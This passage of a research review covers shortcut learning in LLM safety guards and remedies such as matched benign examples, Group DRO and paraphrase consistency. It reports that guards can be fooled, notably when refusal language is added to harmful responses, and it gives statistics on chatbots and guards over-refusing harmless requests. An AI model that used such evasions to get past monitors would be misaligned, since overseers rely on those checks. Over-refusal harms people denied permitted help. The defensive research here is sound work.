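| Direct requests only, both labels | 57.5% | 1.2% | 43.7% |
| Jailbreak-style only, both labels | 2.5% | 2.8% | 16.0% |
| Jailbreak-style harmful only | 1.0% | 54.8% | 44.3% |

When trained without benign examples, the chatbot refused more than half of the benign look-alikes. Adding benign examples cut that to 1.6%, and the chatbot let through only slightly more WildJailbreak attacks. It also became more resistant to the older templates, which came from another source. But the test contained only 250 benign look-alikes, written by the same tool as the training examples, so the 1.6% may not hold for look-alikes written by people.

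Shieldstral, a guard with 3 billion parameters, makes the match closer still by using the same text under both labels (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026). The guard receives a text together with a question about a policy, such as whether the text promotes violence. A violent text is labelled "yes" for that question but "no" for one about kidnapping, for example, so the guard can't determine the answer from the text alone. However, many of these negatives are unsafe texts that violate a different policy, so they mainly teach the guard to tell kinds of harm apart. Learning to separate harmful texts from harmless ones still depends on the safe texts in the data.

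The team added 4.4 million generated examples to the public data. To make each pair of examples, a language model rewrote a safe text so that it violated one policy but not a closely related one, and wrote a question about each policy. On policies that the guard had not seen in training, these examples raised its F1 score from 61.1 to 84.4. Recall rose from 46% to 95%, but precision fell from 91% to 76%.

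The F1 score rose despite a large increase in false alarms. The model before safety training flagged nothing on this test and was right 37.8% of the time, so about 38% of the examples were negatives. The reported precision and recall therefore imply that the share of negatives wrongly flagged rose from about 8% to about 50%. These negatives violated only a related policy, and the pairs were supposed to teach the guard that distinction. The team then averaged this guard's weights with those of a general-purpose model and a guard trained without the generated examples. By the same calculation, this reduced the false-positive rate to about 12%, with recall at 86%. On Aegis v2, an established benchmark, the generated data lowered the F1 score from 88.5 to 87.1, and averaging brought it back to 88.0.

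*SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), from Ant Group, applies pairing to security threats against AI agents, such as attempts to steal data or misuse tools. It used 74 language models to write pairs of risky and benign examples that share surface features, with each model writing both kinds. Using many models makes it harder for the guard to learn one model's stock phrases.

Filtering breaks up some pairs before training, because it is applied to each example separately and can remove a benign example but keep its risky partner. For malicious code and cyberattacks, the fast classifier was trained on 147,935 positives but only 46,562 benign examples written for that kind of risk. The filters also discard any supposedly benign example that a second model classifies as risky. This removes labelling errors, but probably also some of the benign look-alikes that are most useful for training.

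The classifier's remaining negatives are examples of other risks and what the team calls general benign samples, which come from the same paired generation rather than everyday traffic. Karne's guard that was trained without ordinary benign prompts is a reason to check how such a classifier scores everyday requests.

*HaloGuard 1.0* also pairs harmful examples with 155,769 benign twins that keep the topic and much of the vocabulary. Each twin takes one of nine legitimate angles, such as legal, historical or clinical. If these angles were rare among the harmful examples, the guard could learn to treat a scholarly tone as a sign of safety. The developers try to prevent such shortcuts by applying the same added framings and formats to both members of a pair.

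The smaller HaloGuard averaged an F1 score of 90.9 on seven English benchmarks, compared with 87.0 for the best of the other guards tested. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the twins, because the guards differ in nearly everything else. HaloGuard may also have had an advantage because its generator imitated the style of prompts from the training portions of four of the seven benchmarks.

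### What developers of production classifiers disclose

Anthropic has published detailed tests of its Constitutional Classifiers++ but says little about the benign training data. The classifiers were trained on synthetic examples of the kind discussed earlier, and Cunningham and colleagues do not describe matching the form of benign examples to that of harmful ones. The possible improvements they list include training data that better represents production traffic and synthetic examples aimed at the intended boundary between harmful and harmless requests. Matched distractors would be one way to provide such boundary examples.

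One of their observations suggests why such examples might help. They set the thresholds of a probe and a fine-tuned guard so that each flagged 0.1% of the ordinary conversations in WildChat. The two stopped attacks about equally well, but the probe flagged more benign scientific requests. Setting the thresholds on ordinary conversations had not equalized false alarms on the harmless requests closest to the dangerous topic.

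Google DeepMind's account of its Gemini probes, discussed earlier, gives more detail about benign data and reports a separate false-positive rate for hard negatives. An overall refusal rate can hide errors on such prompts. If one in every thousand harmless queries were a scientific question that resembles a dangerous one, and a classifier refused 30% of those questions, the refusals would add only 0.03 percentage points to its overall refusal rate. That rate could still be as low as the 0.05% that Anthropic measured in production.

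## Do other methods or more capable models make matching unnecessary?

Writing matched distractors takes time, and a badly made set can add a new shortcut. Developers could instead change how a classifier learns from the examples they already have, repair it after training, or replace it with a general-purpose model given written instructions. Most of these options still require knowing what the shortcut is.

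### Giving rare groups more weight

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) divides the training examples into groups by label and shortcut, such as benign imperatives and harmful imperatives. It then looks for the classifier weights θ that minimise

max over groups g of (average loss of θ on group g).

Standard training minimises the average loss over all examples, so a rare group has little effect on the classifier. In the two-cue example, Group DRO and matching produce the same classifier, which uses only content and is 90% accurate in every group.

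Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that Group DRO also needs a limit on how closely the network fits its training examples. They trained networks to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, few of whom were blond men. With ordinary settings, accuracy in the worst group was 41.1% for both standard training and Group DRO. A large network can fit every training example almost perfectly, which leaves no group with a high loss for Group DRO to reduce. With a strong penalty on large weights to prevent this, Group DRO reached 86.7% and standard training 37.8%.

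Group DRO requires a group label on every training example. Just Train Twice, a method from 2021, avoids this by training a standard classifier briefly, collecting the training examples it gets wrong, and training a second classifier that counts those examples several times. In the two-cue example, the first classifier's errors are exactly the 5% of each class in which form and label disagree. Counting each of them 19 times makes half of each class imperative, which satisfies the matching condition. Counting them 100 times would make imperative form a sign of safety.

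Someone therefore has to choose the weight. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) chose it by measuring worst-group accuracy on a smaller validation set with group labels. On CivilComments, a collection of online comments in which mentions of some identities correlate with toxicity, worst-group accuracy was 57.4% for standard training, 69.3% for Just Train Twice and 69.9% for Group DRO. Balancing the toxic and non-toxic labels alone did about as well as Group DRO, so these gains may have little to do with correcting the identity shortcut.

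The method depended heavily on the group labels in the validation set. On a set of bird photographs, choosing the settings by average accuracy, without those labels, lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 62.5%. But 119 labelled photographs were enough to choose good settings. A developer using this method therefore has to know the shortcut, but only has to label it in a small part of the data.

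That requirement remains after five years of further work. *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) infers groups from the network's own representation during training, and raises average worst-group accuracy from 83.9% to 87.0% compared with earlier methods that had the same information. It still uses validation data with group labels to refit the last layer and select the final network. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested 20 methods on 12 datasets and found that they helped with some kinds of distribution shift but not others. Raising worst-group accuracy could also lower precision in the worst class, which for a guard could mean more false alarms.

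Like other forms of reweighting, these methods fail when a combination never occurs in the data. Reweighting also did not close the gap in Fomin's tests on held-out datasets.

### Training for consistent scores on paraphrases

A guard that judges meaning should give two wordings of the same text the same score. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, trained for this directly. A small language model paraphrased chatbot responses and discarded paraphrases that it judged to have changed the meaning. For n paraphrases with safety scores pᵢ, the training loss was

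(1/n) Σᵢ |pᵢ − p̂|

where p̂ is a target computed from the guard's own scores. The method needs no new human labels, and nobody has to name the shortcut.

Using the mean as the target made the guards more consistent, partly by pushing all scores towards "safe", but it lowered accuracy. Pinneri and Louizos therefore set the target according to how the scores were spread. For example, if most paraphrases scored low and a few scored high, the target was near the 25th percentile. Across six guards, this method reduced the variation between paraphrases by about 58% and improved accuracy by about 2.5% on average. For the larger Llama Guard 3, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 74.5%.

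In the two-cue example, the classifier gives the request for a birthday poem log-odds of harm of 0.75 when it is phrased as a command and −5.14 when it is phrased as a question. The average is −2.20, the same as a classifier that used only content would give. But if nine of ten paraphrases are still commands, the average is 0.16 and the classifier still flags the poem. The method therefore depends on paraphrases that vary the shortcut, even if the developer does not know what it is. Training also cannot correct an error that affects every paraphrase equally, because the target comes from the guard itself.

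Results on unfamiliar styles, such as legal language and pirate talk, were mixed. Among responses that a guard had confidently rated safe, the share with at least one paraphrase that reversed the verdict rose for three of the six guards. For the larger Granite Guardian, it rose from 18.9% to 26.9%. Some training paraphrases may also have changed the meaning. People rated only 64% of the pairs that the language model accepted as equivalent as close in meaning. A stricter cut-off raised this to 92%, but kept only 6.5% of the pairs that people considered equivalent.

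### Matched data and consistency training together

*DeShortcut-Align* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) combined consistency training with matched data and measured the effect of each. The study trained reasoning models to refuse harmful requests, so its results concern a chatbot's own refusals rather than a separate classifier. Standard training had taught these models to react to alarming words and to the chat template, the fixed markers that surround a user's message. Without the template, the models resisted fewer harmful requests.

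To find the words that most influenced refusal, the team masked each part of a harmful request in turn and measured how much the probability of refusal changed. GPT-4o then wrote harmless requests containing those words as vocabulary-matched distractors. To reduce reliance on the template, the team processed each example a second time with the template hidden from the model's attention and trained the model to give the same safe response.

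The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning. The last column shows the average drop, when the template was missing, in the share of harmful requests the model resisted.

| Training | Harmless requests refused | Fall without the template |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.3% | 6.5 points |
| With matched benign requests | 28.7% | 12.9 points |
| With template consistency | 70.0% | 2.6 points |
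| With both | 31.0% | 3.6 points |

Matching on words removed most of the false refusals but nearly doubled the model's dependence on the template. This is some of the clearest evidence that matching can shift a model's reliance from one shortcut to another. Most of the increase came from one of three test sets, where the gap grew from 6.8 to 21.1 points. With supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning, the average gap grew only from 12.8 to 14.4 points. Consistency training fixed the template shortcut but barely changed the word shortcut, so neither method could replace the other. Using both lowered the share of harmful requests resisted with the template in place from 99.9% to 97.1%.

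### What guards learned from refusals

Guards that judge a chatbot's responses can learn to treat refusals as unharmful because of how developers produce training examples. Safety-trained models often supply the unharmful responses to harmful prompts, usually by refusing, while models without such training supply the harmful ones. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reports that WildGuardMix, the dataset behind WildGuard, contains 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts, all labeled "unharmful". In GR-Train, another dataset, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labeled "harmful".

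A response that includes refusal language can still contain harmful content. The researchers added refusal language to harmful responses and measured how many each guard stopped flagging. As a control, they added neutral text instead.

| Guard | Training data | Failures with refusal language | Failures with neutral text |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | WildGuardMix | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | GR-Train | 21.7% | 5.0% |
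| GuardReasoner 8B | GR-Train | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | Aegis2 | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Derived from Aegis2 | 4.9% | 3.6% |

Aegis2 includes 5,200 generated safe responses, among them direct refusals, explanations of the danger, offers of other help and changes of subject. This variety may have protected the last two guards, but the evidence is correlational because the guards also differ in other ways. Unlike matching, adding these responses did not put refusal language under the harmful label, because they were all safe. Reweighting WildGuardMix could not do so either, because that dataset contains no harmful refusals.

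Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, whose training data are not public, showed the same shortcut. In the three model families with two sizes, the smaller guard failed 6 to 7 percentage points more often on average. Larger models therefore seem to rely on the shortcut less, but size alone did not remove it.

Feng and colleagues then repaired seven guards without retraining them. They kept each guard's weights fixed and learned an on/off switch for each of its small internal components. The components left on had to reproduce the guard's normal verdicts, and those switched off had to account for its mistaken ones, with a penalty to keep the number switched off small. Permanently switching off between 0.7% and 8.6% of the components cut the average failure rate from 16.4% to 3.4%. The repair also worked on a second dataset, and the guards still recognised genuine refusals almost as well as before.

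Part of the improvement may come from flagging more responses of every kind. For the smaller Llama Guard 3, recall on unaltered responses rose from 64.2% to 77.3%, but the F1 score fell from 66.8 to 65.3. Those figures imply that its false-positive rate roughly doubled, from about 6% to 12%. By the same calculation, WildGuard's false-positive rate rose only from about 2% to 3%, while its failures fell from 37.7% to 2.9%, so increased flagging overall is unlikely to explain most of its improvement. The method also needs examples that trigger the shortcut, so someone must already have found the shortcut.

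### Do generative classifiers avoid shortcuts?

Most classifiers learn the probability of a label given a text. A generative classifier instead learns how probable a text is under each label, then chooses the label that makes the text most probable, after allowing for how common each label is. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) argue that such a classifier has to model the whole input, so it cannot stop learning once it has found an easy cue. On CivilComments, their classifier's worst-group accuracy was 61.4%, compared with 53.3% for standard training. Its overall accuracy was much lower, at 79.8% compared with 90.6%.

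A generative classifier models every feature, but a shortcut still influences its verdict. It computes weights as in the two-cue example, by applying Bayes' rule to the frequency of each cue under each label. It would learn that 95% of harmful prompts are imperatives and flag the birthday poem too.

Kasa, Raavi and colleagues at Amazon tested the claim in *Generative vs Discriminative?* (2026) with two small networks of nearly equal size (17,410 and 18,440 parameters). They trained both on the same artificial data, in which a misleading cue agreed with the label 90% of the time. The generative network did worse than the discriminative one in the worst group, and more data did not fully solve the problem. A pair of small transformers gave the same result.

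The researchers also compared BERT with a generative classifier built on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy was 44.8% for BERT and 32.8% for GPT-2. These models differ in more than their training objective, and each result comes from a single random seed. A hybrid that reads the text and then predicts the label as the next word beat BERT at some sizes when both were trained from scratch, scoring 54.0% against 42.2% for a BERT of similar size. With pretrained models, the hybrid scored 40.6%, below BERT.

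The two studies used different networks and different rules for choosing the final version, which may explain why their results on CivilComments conflict. The controlled experiments are the better evidence on whether the generative approach itself prevents shortcuts, and they indicate that it does not.

### General models with a written policy

A general-purpose model that receives only instructions cannot learn a shortcut from a guard's training data. In early 2025, researchers at CeSIA, an AI safety organisation, compared such models with specialised products for *BELLS*, their benchmark of monitoring systems. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) reports that general models asked whether a prompt was harmful did better than the specialised products. Some of those products flagged any request placed in a jailbreak template, even one for a hot chocolate recipe, but missed plainly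 worded harmful questions.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to products such as Prompt Guard, which Meta designed to detect attacks rather than harmful topics. The researchers also excluded harmless requests in jailbreak templates from the overall score because they considered these requests ambiguous. A high score therefore does not show that a general model avoids the shortcut that the specialised systems relied on.

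*SafePyramid* (2026) notes that guards trained on fixed risk categories are less suited to applying a new policy supplied in the prompt. The system in *CourtGuard* (2026) applies written policies without retraining and outperformed fixed guards on eight safety benchmarks. For images, *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) reports that one specialised guard scored 84.6 on its own safety benchmark but 43.6 on another. Reinforcement learning on the same training data improved performance on other benchmarks, so the guard's narrowness was partly due to its training method.

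More capable models do not necessarily raise fewer false alarms. In the comparisons described earlier, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged more hard negatives than a trained probe did, and GPT-6 Astra flagged more clean web pages than a small trained detector did. The probe and the detector had an advantage, however, because they were tested on data similar to their training data.

### Cost and speed

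Using a model of the same size to check every message roughly doubles the computation and adds a delay. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* describes this as a reasonable trade-off in critical applications. The paper also tests a vote among three models, which raised the best detection rate from 90% to 94% on 100 prompts but needs three checks per message. For comparison, it cites 23.7% added computation for Anthropic's original Constitutional Classifiers. An activation probe adds almost none. *BELLS-O* (2026) now tests 33 systems, including general models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on detection, false alarms, cost and delay.

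Companies can save money by screening messages with a cheap classifier and sending only the suspicious ones to an expensive model. The expensive model can correct the classifier's false alarms, but it never receives the attacks the classifier misses. Suppose the two-cue classifier screens messages from users whose phrasing is unrelated to harm. At a threshold of 0.5, it forwards half of the benign messages and half of the attacks, so even a perfect second model would catch at most half of the attacks. A matched classifier would forward 10% of the benign messages and 90% of the attacks, so matching remains useful in the first stage.

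### Which methods can replace matched data?

| Method | What the developer must know or supply | Extra cost in use | Relation to matched data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | The shortcut, labelled in every training example | None | Can replace it if every combination of label and shortcut occurs often enough |
| Just Train Twice | The shortcut, labelled in a validation set | None | The same, but sensitive to the chosen weight |
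| Paraphrase consistency | Paraphrases that vary the shortcut | None | Complement, but untested against it |
| Template consistency | Which part of the input is the template | None | Complement, tested with it in chatbots |
| Component suppression | Examples that trigger the shortcut | None | Possible repair for a finished guard, but untested against it |
| Generative classifier | Nothing about the shortcut | One pass per label | Not a dependable replacement |
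| General model with a policy | A clear written policy | A full model call per message | Can replace a trained guard where the cost is acceptable |

Karne's distillation term also complements matching, since it worked alongside matched prompts. Of the methods in the table, only template consistency was compared with matched data in the same experiment, and that experiment did not train a guard. A fair test of the others would start each method from the same guard and dataset, allow each the same amount of human work, and measure recall on new sources at the same false-positive rate.
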